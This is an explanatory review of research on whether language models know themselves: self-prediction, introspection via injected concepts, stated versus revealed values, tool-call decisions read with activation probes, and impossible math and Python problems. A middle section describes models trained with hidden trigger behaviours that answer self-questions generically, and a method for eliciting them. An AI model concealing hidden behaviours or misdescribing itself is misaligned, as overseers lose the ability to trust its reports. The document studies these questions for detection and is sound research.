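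A model trained to describe itself can end up describing its old behavior, though the evidence is mixed. After training, Qwen's predictions had a correlation of 0.949 with its old behavior and 0.851 with its new behavior. According to the paper, Llama also partly describes its old behavior, but its published correlations are 0.736 for the old behavior and 0.934 for the new. Either way, a developer who trains a model to describe itself has to measure its behavior again afterward. The improvement from training also didn't carry over consistently to the other evaluations.

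### Generic reports that are true

All of this concerns predictions of what a model will do. None of the nine evaluations asked a model whether it was missing information, and a generic report of missing information can be correct. For example, any chatbot without a search tool is right to say that it doesn't know today's share prices.

Some reports don't require self-knowledge. The input shows whether a file is attached, so a second model given the same input could report that it's missing just as well. Self-knowledge matters more when a model reports whether it knows a fact, because one model may know something that another doesn't.

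The exam evaluation comes closest to testing whether a model's report about itself is about that model, but it can hardly settle the question. Only 4% of the variation is specific to a model, so a model would do nearly as well by describing what AI assistants find hard as by describing itself. The evaluation also compares whole subjects, and two models with the same score in law may know different cases. Kadavath and colleagues provide a better test by comparing two models, each of which was slightly more confident on questions that only it could answer. A stronger version would use current models of equal overall accuracy and ask them in words whether they know each answer. If "I don't know" is a stock phrase, both models should say it equally often about any given question.

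### Models that predict themselves better than others can

The main evidence against the generic explanation comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and GPT-4o on the same kind of examples about Llama. Llama predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o is the stronger model and should have done at least as well if everything useful were in the examples.

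Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also had an advantage in predicting itself, with 49.4% accuracy compared with Llama's 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o. More examples didn't close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2%.

The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions asking GPT-4o about itself. On prompts where its response had changed, its predictions matched the new response 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. If GPT-4o had memorized a description of itself, its predictions would have kept matching the old response.

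Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", it works out internally that the word would be "Fuji" and answers "u". This would explain why the models failed at questions about longer responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since they can't compose a whole story internally before answering.

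Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behavior on a question close to Blandfort and Pawar's. In predicting whether Llama would be swayed by a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

### The objection from similarity

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers another explanation for the advantage models have in predicting themselves. A model that would also continue with "Fuji" can predict Llama's second letter from its own answer, while a model that would continue with "Everest" will get it wrong. Similar models should therefore predict each other well, and Llama is most similar to itself. To show special access, a model has to predict its own answers better than a very similar model can.

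Song and colleagues tested this with 21 open models and pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical. They measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the sentences:

Δ = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They then asked each model which sentence was better and checked how well its answers tracked Δ for itself and for every other model. A model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than the similarity between models would predict. The comparisons included very close relatives, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. Models were usually right both when asked directly and when judged by their probabilities, but the two methods agreed only weakly (kappa of about 0.25).

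This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, who also found that models predicted themselves poorly before training. Song and colleagues tested only models without such training. Neither study tested whether a trained model would keep its advantage over a near twin. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than at modeling others, but he doesn't think this shows that they are aware of their own processing.

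Blandfort and Pawar trained four models in a similar way to Binder and colleagues. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its own single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behavior rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. They suggest that a model's activations already partly represent its next response, and training can teach the model to use that information, but no single conversation contains information about how often the model gives in across hundreds of them.

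If that is right, a model's reports that it doesn't know a fact may be more trustworthy than its descriptions of its character. Whether it can answer a question concerns its next response, and the probabilities it gives the possible answers are available while it processes the question. Binder and colleagues propose that a model could turn those probabilities into words such as "I'm 80% confident".

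Later work also supports the idea that models have some self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations written by models from other families, including stronger ones. The objection from similarity applies here too, because none of those other models was very similar to the model being explained.

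### Detecting a planted thought

In a more direct test of introspection, Lindsey steered Claude models toward a concept, then asked whether they detected an injected thought. The models detected some injections and rarely reported one that hadn't happened. They couldn't have learned from the text of the prompt which trials had an injection.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could tell injections from ordinary trials without monitoring its own activations. An injection makes the model's state unusual, so the model could give the same answers by detecting only that something is unusual. The researchers added trials with no injection, in which the prompt said the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which could tell injections from ordinary trials, often called these trials injections too. When offered "manipulated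 text" as a third answer, neither model could reliably separate the two kinds of manipulation.

Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, and a model might monitor its state correctly without knowing what had disturbed it. Their result shows that detecting an injection doesn't establish introspection, but it doesn't show that these models lack it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) points to a similar limit, since models could detect that something had happened without being able to identify the injected concept.

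Singh and colleagues also reexamined experiments in which a model seems to read its own activations. Earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some labeled examples, and asked it to place new sentences. A simple classifier that saw only the initial codes for the words did as well as the model or better. When the labels followed an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always naming the larger group. The model could therefore have succeeded in the earlier experiments without access to its activations.

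*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies the same standard to a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. One model writes a sentence and judges whether its own temperature was high or low. A second model is given the same prompt and sentence and judges the first model's temperature. If the second does equally well, the first may only be judging by how strange the sentence is.

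The best-controlled positive result that Singh and colleagues discuss is from Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models could then report those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have inferred them from general knowledge of AI assistants. They may have stored the weights as facts about themselves rather than observed their own decisions, but that may be good enough for an observer who wants a true report.

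### Getting past the stock answer

A model that gives a generic answer about itself may still know something more specific. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) studied versions of the open model Qwen3-14B with hidden behaviors, such as switching to French after a rare string. They say that such models tend to give generic answers like "I am helpful and harmless" when asked about themselves in general terms.

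The researchers found the direction that separated a model's activations on its special training data from those on neutral prompts. They then trained a small add-on to keep that direction active while the model described itself. With the add-on, the models reported the hidden behavior in all seven cases. The method uses the model's training data, so some reports might only reflect that data, but some predicted harmful behavior that was not obvious from it.

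A report can be specific and still be false. An earlier add-on, trained once on many models and then applied to new ones, worked well in some cases and failed completely in others. Where it failed, more than 95% of its reports described behaviors that the model didn't have.

### Stated values and actual choices

Research on models' values compares stated preferences (the principles a model endorses) with revealed preferences (the choices it makes in particular situations). The size of the gap between the two depends heavily on how researchers measure each one, as it does in research on human attitudes.

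*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured how 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. Each model's stated ranking came from comparing values in the abstract, and its revealed ranking came from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation rose to about 0.7. The forced answers to the abstract questions had apparently mixed strong preferences with nearly random picks.

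When models could answer "equal" or "depends" in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. They chose those answers so often that too few clear choices remained for a meaningful ranking. The same models can look fairly consistent or completely inconsistent, depending on which answers the researchers allow. Giving models their own stated ranking before the dilemmas didn't reliably make them more consistent, and it made the Claude models less consistent.

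A gap between two percentages can also be hard to interpret. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) reports that 24 models claimed to be 77.5% altruistic but acted altruistically only 65.6% of the time. The first figure is an average rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, converted to a percentage. The second is the share of unselfish options the models chose in 17 scenarios. A rating of 5.65 isn't a prediction of how often a model will choose the unselfish option, and harder scenarios would have widened the gap without any change in the models.

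The scenarios also told the models that they were advising a friend, so their choices were recommendations, not sacrifices of their own. One scenario asked whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and waiting, the "selfish" answer, may be the better advice. In a pilot version with a balanced third option, every model chose that option every time. Andric's correlation between self-report and choices avoids the problem of units. It was .36, but with only 24 models, the true value could be from about zero to .66.

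In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about a general principle and then gave them concrete choices. The probability of following a principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But some of the concrete choices don't match the general question well. One general question was whether people put attractiveness ahead of money when choosing a partner. For the concrete version, the researchers told the model that it was Peter and asked which of two women he liked. A model could answer that most people care more about looks and still have Peter choose the richer woman without contradicting itself.

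In another pair, the model first answered whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes in occupations, then chose "she" or "he" for a nurse, with no neutral option. Choosing "she" may reveal a stereotype, but the model could act on the stated principle only by choosing "he".

Models' responses are much more predictable from other responses in the same format. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of their other choices of this kind. But the paper also reports a gap between those preferences and the models' behavior, so a preference can be stable in one format and still fail to guide what a model does in another.

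## Knowing that a tool is needed and not calling it

A model that can't answer a question on its own may be able to use a tool, such as a web search or a calculator. It writes a request in a fixed format, called a tool call, and the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The software can log every call, so it is usually clear whether the model called a tool. It is harder to establish whether the model needed one. Pal and colleagues avoided having to establish this in their search experiment by comparing only the order of the search rates.

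### Judging and calling

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, gave 18 models the same 1,076 tasks in two tests, a method they named KAPRO. In the judging test, the prompt contained the task and a list of tools, and the model had to mark each tool "true" if the task required it or "false" if the model's own abilities were enough. In the acting test, the model received the task with the tools available and could call them or not.

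They scored both tests by comparing the set of tools the model picked, X, with the set the task required, T:

score = |X ∩ T| / |X ∪ T|

The numerator is the number of tools in both sets, and the denominator is the number in either. If a task requires a weather tool and an email tool and the model calls only the weather tool, it scores 1/2. If it calls both and also a translator, it scores 2/3. When a task requires no tools, the model scores 1 for picking none and 0 for picking any. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the 310 tasks that required tools throughout and the 398 that required none, such as translating or summarizing a text.

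| Model | Tools required: judging | Tools required: acting | No tools required: judging | No tools required: acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, instruct | 98.7 | 57.3 | 8.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 97.7 | 97.2 | 24.6 | 18.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.6 | 55.9 | 41.0 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 | 96.6 | 81.5 | 94.2 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.0 | 93.9 | 68.1 | 32.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 98.4 | 96.2 | 44.7 | 14.5 |

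The instruct version of Qwen3-235B answers directly, while the thinking version reasons in writing first. On tasks that required tools, the instruct version scored 98.7 for judging whether a tool was needed but only 57.3 for acting. It judged correctly and then acted wrongly on 43.9% of these tasks, and did the reverse on 1.3%. The thinking version had almost no gap, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that reasoning helps models turn correct judgments into calls. But DeepSeek-R1 also reasons first, and it scored nearly the same on these tasks as the instruct version of Qwen.

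The score of 98.7 is also weak evidence of good judgment. The standard test had no distractors, so on tasks that required tools, a model could score close to 100 by marking every tool as required. The instruct version seems to have done roughly that everywhere. On tasks that required no tools, it scored 8.0 for judging, meaning it marked at least one tool as required in 92% of them.

Its calls hardly depended on need either. It made the required call on 61% of the tasks that needed a single tool, and it called a tool on 55% of the tasks that needed none. Its statements and actions do conflict, since it answered "required" nearly every time and made calls only a little more than half the time. However, there is little sign that it recognized which tasks needed a tool. The thinking version also improved partly because it called tools more often in general, including on 81% of the tasks that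 needed none.

### Calls that the task didn't require

GPT-5 is a better example of a model that judges well and then acts differently, because its judgments distinguished tasks that required tools from tasks that didn't. On 39% of the tasks that required no tools, it correctly marked every tool as unnecessary in one test but called a tool in the other test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking judged fewer of these tasks correctly, but it called a tool on 94% of those it judged correctly.

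Other tasks combined a request that needed a tool with one that didn't, such as asking for the capital of France and today's weather there. GPT-5 correctly judged the need for a tool but acted wrongly on 73.6% of these tasks, and its mistakes included both missing and needless calls.

A needless call is weaker evidence of inconsistency than a missing one. The judging prompt contained a rule to mark a tool "false" if the model could manage without it, while the acting prompt contained only the task. Someone can truthfully say they don't need a calculator for 34 × 75 and still pick up the one on the desk. The extra calls added time and expense but often did no other harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking completed 96% of the tasks that required no tools.

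Also, these calls may not have been needless for every model. Li and colleagues had language models label each tool by fixed criteria, such as whether it uses live or private data, changes something in the outside world, or does complex calculations. Human labels for 400 tools matched the automatic ones about 90% of the time. But the labels were the same for all 18 models, and a calculation that is easy for one model may be too hard for another.

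### Measuring what each model needs

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, determined separately for each model which problems required a tool. They had the model attempt each problem ten times without tools, and counted a tool as unnecessary if all ten answers were right and necessary otherwise. They then gave the model the same problem with a tool available and recorded whether the model called it.

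They tested four small open models on 4,000 arithmetic problems, with a calculator as the tool:

| Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 438 | 140 | 1,526 | 1,896 | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 253 | 581 | 481 | 2,685 | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 419 | 1,204 | 335 | 2,042 | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 526 | 1,559 | 600 | 1,315 | 54.0% |

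Mismatches between need and action therefore made up about a quarter to a half of cases. Qwen3-8B mostly made needless calls, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly missed necessary ones, failing to use the calculator on 1,204 of the 1,623 problems where it needed to. On 817 factual questions from the TruthfulQA test, where the models had a search tool, mismatch rates ranged from 30.8% to 41.8%.

The definition of need is strict. A model that gets a problem right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of getting it right on all ten attempts (0.95¹⁰), so there is a 40% chance that it will be counted as needing the calculator. Answering such a problem directly may be sensible if a call is slow or expensive. When Cheng and colleagues used five attempts instead of ten, the average share of arithmetic problems that counted as needing a tool fell from 32.0% to 26.2%, and with fifteen it rose to 34.7%. They say their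 conclusions don't depend on the number of attempts, but they report only how the share changes, not whether the mismatches and their causes change too.

A tool also doesn't always help a model that needs one. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the factual accuracy of models' answers with and without a web search. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote descriptions, searching improved only 44% of those that had scored low or middling without it. It also made 32% of the high-scoring ones worse. A model that can't answer well alone may therefore be right to skip a search, though it would have to predict that the search wouldn't help.

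### One direction for need, another for action

Cheng and colleagues divide the decision whether to call a tool into two stages. The model first recognizes whether it needs the tool, then acts on that recognition by calling the tool or answering directly. A mismatch could arise at either stage, so they looked for signs of both stages in the models' activations.

The researchers trained two sets of linear probes, one to predict whether the model needed the tool and the other to predict whether it would call the tool. Both sets used activations from before the model began its reply. They trained separate probes for every layer and for each of the last 20 tokens of the prompt, using 70% of the problems for training and the rest for testing.

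The probes were scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. Probes for whether a tool was needed scored above 0.4 across wide areas of most models on arithmetic, but in far fewer places on TruthfulQA. Probes for whether the model would call a tool did better, scoring above 0.4 in most places on both tasks.

Each probe has a list of weights, which defines a direction in the space of activations. Cheng and colleagues compared the direction for need, n, with the direction for action, a, using the cosine of the angle between them:

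cos θ = (n · a) / (|n| |a|)

The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two Qwen models, it was fairly high in some middle layers during arithmetic, but close to 0 in the last layers at the final token, where the model selects its next word. The larger Llama 3.1 70B had cosines of −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for TruthfulQA at the very end. Cheng and colleagues believe these near-zero values explain why a model can contain a usable signal of whether it needs a tool and still make the wrong decision about calling one.

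### What the right angle shows

A low cosine is what one would expect from two probes trained on weakly correlated labels. To see why, suppose the activations have been rescaled so that they vary equally in every direction, with no correlation between directions. Suppose also that the probes predict need and action perfectly. For an activation h, need is then n · h and action is a · h, and the correlation between the two is

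(n · a) / (|n| |a|)

This is the same formula as the cosine. In this idealized case, the angle between the probes contains no information beyond the correlation between the labels.

That correlation, calculated from the counts in the arithmetic table, is 0.22 for Qwen3-8B, 0.16 for Qwen3-4B, 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.07 for Llama 3.2 3B. For TruthfulQA it ranges from 0.06 to 0.23. Two nearly unrelated labels would tend to give two nearly perpendicular directions even if the model had no separate stages. The low cosine may therefore only restate, in geometric terms, that whether the models call a tool is at most weakly related to whether they need it.

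The drop in the cosine across the layers of the Qwen models is more interesting because the labels were the same at every layer, so something about the activations must have changed. A link between need and action could be disappearing, as Cheng and colleagues suggest. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and stretching the space changes angles without changing what a probe can predict.

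Noise in the probes' weights also pushes cosines toward 0. Each activation of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, but the arithmetic probes had only about 2,800 training problems, so the training data could be separated along many different directions. Training two need probes on different halves of the problems would show how much the noise lowers the cosine. If even those two had a cosine of only 0.1, a cosine near 0 between need and action would be weak evidence that their directions differ. The researchers could also select problems so that need and action correlated at about 0.5, and check whether the cosine still fell sharply in the last layers.

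### Blaming recognition or action

To find out which stage causes the mismatches, Cheng and colleagues treated the need probe's reading at the last layer and token as the model's recognition of whether it needed a tool. If the probe was wrong and the model acted in line with it, they counted an error of recognition. If the probe was right and the model did the opposite, they counted an error in turning recognition into action. In both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, most mismatches on both tasks were of the second kind, and many occurred even when the probe's confidence was very high.

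They then let the probe control the tool calls on the test problems. If the probe predicted that the model needed the tool, the software forced the model to begin a call. Otherwise, it blocked the call. The last column of the table gives the mismatch rate for a model that never calls a tool, calculated from the share of all problems on which the model needed one.

| Model and task | Model chooses | Probe controls calls | Never calling |
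|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

The most striking result, the fall in the mismatch rate from 41.6% to 9.4%, is due in large part to Qwen3-8B rarely needing the calculator. Simply taking the calculator away would have lowered the rate to about 14.5%. The probe was more useful for Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic, where never calling the tool would have slightly raised the mismatch rate.

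Controlling the calls doesn't independently confirm the tracing. Once the software forces every call to match the probe, the remaining mismatch rate is simply the probe's error rate. Let r be the share of recognition errors, s the share of second-stage errors, and k the share of cases where the probe is wrong and the model departs from it, and so happens to act correctly. Before the intervention, the mismatch rate is r + s. The probe's error rate is r + k. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, subtracting one from the other gives

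s − k = 41.6% − 9.4% = 32.2%

So second-stage errors must make up at least 32.2 of the 41.6 points, or 77% of all mismatches. That is also the relative reduction the researchers report from controlling the calls. The same arithmetic applies to any predictor that is more accurate than the model's own choices. If a separate program predicted need equally well by counting the digits in each problem, the tracing would assign just as many errors to the second stage, even though the program isn't part of the model.

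The probe's high certainty doesn't settle the matter either. It measures how far an activation lies from the probe's dividing line, which may be unrelated to how sure the model is. A probe with more weights than training examples can also assign high certainty to examples it was trained on, and the comparison of certainty with tool calls covered all the problems, including the training set.

### The model's judgment or the problem's difficulty

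The two-stage account therefore depends on whether the need probe detects a judgment the model has made or just how hard the problem looks. The arithmetic problems came from 13 families, including single additions such as 21 + 59, products of two three-digit numbers, and sums of up to 39 one-digit terms. A person who had never used these models could guess fairly well which problems they would get wrong. The models' activations certainly contain the length of a problem and the size of its numbers, because the models need both to solve it.

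Cheng and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They suggest that a model's need for a tool is easier to read from its activations on arithmetic because a hard sum looks hard, while a factual question gives few clues to its difficulty. The need probes' weaker results on TruthfulQA fit that explanation. The probes still did better than chance there in many places, but that may be because some topics are harder than others for every model.

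Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the difficulty explanation more directly in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. Their 18 kinds of task range from easy, such as naming the capital of France, to nearly impossible without a tool, such as looking up an invented place. They trained one probe on whether Qwen3-4B had failed each task without tools, and another only on whether the task came from the easy or the hard group. They then used each probe to guide the model's tool calls.

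At one setting, the probe trained on failures gave 84.8% correct answers with 0.456 calls per task, and the probe trained on difficulty gave 82.2% with 0.469. The model's own failures therefore added some useful information, but a probe trained without them came close. The comparison isn't quite fair to the difficulty probe, which had 600 training examples instead of 900. Sun and colleagues say their results don't show that the failure probe is independent of visible difficulty.

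They also found that a probe worked about as well on kinds of task it hadn't seen in training, as long as they belonged to the same broad category. On six sets of search questions, without retraining, it ranked a question that needed a search above one that didn't 67% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the probe doesn't just recognize particular kinds of task, but it may be detecting difficulty, which can also be visible across many kinds of task.

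A sharper test would compare two models on problems that only one of them can solve, as Kadavath and colleagues did. Cheng and colleagues' data must contain many such problems, since Llama 3.2 3B needed the calculator for 52% of the arithmetic problems and Qwen3-8B for only 14%. If a probe detects a model's judgment of its own ability, that model's activations should predict its failures on these problems better than the other model's activations do. The baseline would be a text classifier given only the digits and operators.

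Cheng and colleagues corrected between 66% and 100% of the mistaken calls and omissions by steering along the action direction, so that direction does influence calls. They didn't steer along the need direction, and they describe the need probe's results as correlational, because no output faithfully represents what the model recognizes internally. Testing whether steering along the need direction changes calls would still be informative. If steering toward "needed" made the models call tools more often, the need signal would have some influence on action, and the two stages would not be completely disconnected. If nothing changed, the model's judgment of need might not affect its calls, or the probe might be reading a property of the problem that isn't used in the decision.

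Probes also make many mistakes on more varied tasks. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports on a probe that predicted whether GPT-OSS would require an external tool at each step of a task. The probe correctly flagged 760 of the 1,027 steps that required a tool and wrongly flagged 225 of the 966 that didn't. Its accuracy was 75%, which is too low to treat any single reading as what the model "knew".

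### Does following the probe improve the answers?

Cheng and colleagues report how often calls matched need, but not whether the final answers improved. Sun and colleagues measured both calls and answers. They used their probe to start the model's reply with a short sentence, such as "I need to use a tool for this question", and let the model continue. Across six models, this cut tool calls by 38% while accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points.

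Results varied widely around this average. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 69.7% with Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 83.1% to 88.3% with Llama 3.3 70B. The 70B model often didn't follow the inserted sentence, and its accuracy and number of tool calls hardly changed when the researchers adjusted the probe's threshold. Its improvement therefore can't have depended much on which tasks the probe picked out.

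### Asking the model in words

In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues replaced the probe with a question. Before each problem, they asked the model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a tool call was necessary. Then they told it to answer the original request.

On arithmetic, the models' calls contradicted their answers in 2.1% of cases for Qwen3-8B, 3.9% for Qwen3-4B, 5.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.6% for Llama 3.2 3B. These rates are much lower than the mismatch rates the researchers found with the probe. On TruthfulQA, the rate ranged from zero for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4% for Qwen3-4B.

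But the models' answers correlated only weakly with their measured need, at most 0.23. Llama 3.1 8B said "no" to all 817 TruthfulQA questions and then never searched, although it had failed at least once on 228 of them. Judging by its answers, this model always acted consistently and failed only to recognize when it needed to search, which is the opposite of the diagnosis from the probe.

Cheng and colleagues point out that a "yes" or "no" already in the conversation encourages the model to act accordingly. Asking the models first also changed what they did. Qwen3-8B changed its decision about the calculator on 49.3% of the arithmetic problems, compared with when it was given the problem directly.

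These figures also show how often the models' answers match what they do when nobody asks first. Qwen3-8B's answer differed from its next action on 2.1% of problems, and that action differed from its original one on 49.3%, so its answer must have differed from its original action on 47.2% to 51.4% of problems. Llama 3.1 8B always answered "no" on TruthfulQA but had searched on 220 of the questions when nobody asked first, so its answer differed from its original action on 26.9% of them.

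So the small mismatches came largely from putting the question and the action in the same conversation. When they were in separate conversations, what Qwen3-8B said about needing help gave almost no indication of whether it would use the calculator. Separate conversations are closer to ordinary use, in which people ask for an answer without first asking whether the model needs help.

Other models differ in how closely their tool calls match what they say they need. Wu and colleagues asked seven models whether they needed help with a task, without mentioning tools, and then gave them the chance to use one. When the task was to describe people, places and other things mentioned in real chat logs, GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had said it needed help. Llama 3.2 3B searched every time, whatever it had said, and GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying it didn't need help. For most of the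 open models, a small classifier trained on the model's activations predicted whether it needed help better than the model's own statements did. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on measurements of when help was needed, whereas the models were given only the question.

Even so, what a model says can be nearly as useful as a probe. Sun and colleagues also asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task without tools, and used the probability it gave to "No" to guide its tool calls. With about 0.76 calls per task, this method produced 87.1% correct answers, compared with 90.4% for the probe.

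A model can also say that it will use a tool and then fail to because it formats the call incorrectly. When Sun and colleagues told models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool, the two Llama models described the calls they were going to make but didn't write them in a valid format. Llama 3.3 70B made no valid calls on 2,250 tasks, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. It would be odd to call this a failure to act on what the model knew, because it was apparently trying to. When a call is missing from a log, it is therefore worth checking whether the reply contains a failed attempt at one.

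### When commercial models search

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested five commercial products with their makers' own search tools. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about widely known facts and 200 about details from news articles from November 17 and 18, 2025, which were probably too recent to be in the models' training data. One news question asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Every question included the option "Not enough information to answer".

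GPT-5 mini searched on 91.5% of the news questions and Grok 4 Fast on 90%, and each searched on only 1% of the other questions. When they searched, they were usually right. These products seem to have usually searched when they needed information.

Mistral Small searched on only 39 of the 191 news questions with valid results, and it answered 38 of those correctly. On the other 152, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, answered correctly 42 times and answered incorrectly 20 times. In those 90 cases, the model seems to have known that it lacked a fact but didn't search for it. A general habit of abstaining probably doesn't explain them, because without the search tool the model chose that option on 43% of the news questions and almost never on the well-known facts.

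The instructions may also explain this result. They told Mistral Small to answer "based on your knowledge", which makes "not enough information" a correct answer. But they also told it to search only for current information or for obscure facts it didn't know, which should have covered most of the news questions. The two instructions therefore encouraged different behavior. Pathirage and Srijomkwan later discovered that GPT-5 mini had received neither instruction because of a programming error, so its results aren't directly comparable with Mistral Small's.

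They couldn't draw firm conclusions about the other two products. Their software recorded a search for every question put to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether or not the model had searched. It also cut off Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies after 100 tokens, which may be why that model so often abstained after searching.

Visible cues also complicate these results. About 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", compared with one of the 200 questions about well-known facts.

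| Product | Searched, news question with a time cue | Searched, news question without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

A model could do well on the questions with cues by following a sensible rule, such as searching whenever a question mentions 2025, without checking what it knows. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast still searched on most of the questions without a cue, so they can't be relying only on time words, though a question about an exact price change in a particular city also looks like one to look up.

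A reminder could help separate the explanations for Mistral Small, as it did for Ben, who drove toward a bridge he knew was closed. After the model chose "not enough information", a user could reply, "You can search the web." If the model then searched and found the answer, it was able to use the tool, and it hadn't done so earlier either because the original instructions held it back or because it failed to connect the missing fact with searching. Repeating the test without the words "based on your knowledge" would help show which.

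## Answering questions that have no answer

The expression cot(−540°) has no value, so a web search can't help a model find it. Cotangent is cosine divided by sine, and the sine of −540° is 0, so the calculation would mean dividing −1 by 0. Language models sometimes answer 0 anyway. They also sometimes say that the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")` returns "True", although Python stops with an error because numbers have no `startswith` method.

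Math and Python problems with no answer are useful for testing because the rules of math and Python determine whether an answer exists. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) used them to find out whether models fail to detect that a problem is impossible or detect it and answer anyway.

### A direction for impossible problems

Du and Hu built 800 pairs each of math and Python prompts. Both prompts in a pair involve the same operation, but only one has an answer. For example, one prompt asks for 84 ÷ 0 and its partner asks for an ordinary division. The impossible prompts were no longer or shorter overall than the answerable ones, so length couldn't reveal which prompts were impossible.

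The researchers gave the prompts to 11 open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded each model's activations just before it began to reply. Most of the variation in these activations reflects topic and phrasing. To reduce it, they removed the 100 directions along which the answerable prompts varied most. They then computed a direction from half of the prompts:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / |m₁ − m₀|

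Here m₁ is the average remaining activation for impossible prompts and m₀ is the average for answerable ones. The score for each prompt in the other half was the cosine between its activation and d.

Du and Hu measured how well the scores separated the two groups with AUC, the area under the ROC curve. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen impossible prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two impossible prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two answerable ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the impossible prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs and the AUC is 0.75. Du and Hu's direction had a mean AUC of 0.939 across the 22 combinations of model and subject, ranging from 0.841 to 0.993.

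This average combines results that differ widely between kinds of problem. The table gives results for some of the 24 categories, from an earlier set of eight models.

| Category | Example | AUC, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent series | 1² + 2² + 3² + … | 1.000 in all eight |
| Common divisor with an irrational number | gcd(6, π) | 1.000 in all eight |
| Division by zero | 84 ÷ 0 | 0.970 to 1.000 |
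| Choosing more items than there are | C(3, 10) | 0.764 to 0.999 |
| Missing operation in Python | `(5).append(1)` | 0.625 to 0.892 |
| Undefined trigonometric value | cot(0) | 0.674 to 0.870 |
| Inverse of a singular matrix | rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) | 0.552 to 0.958 |

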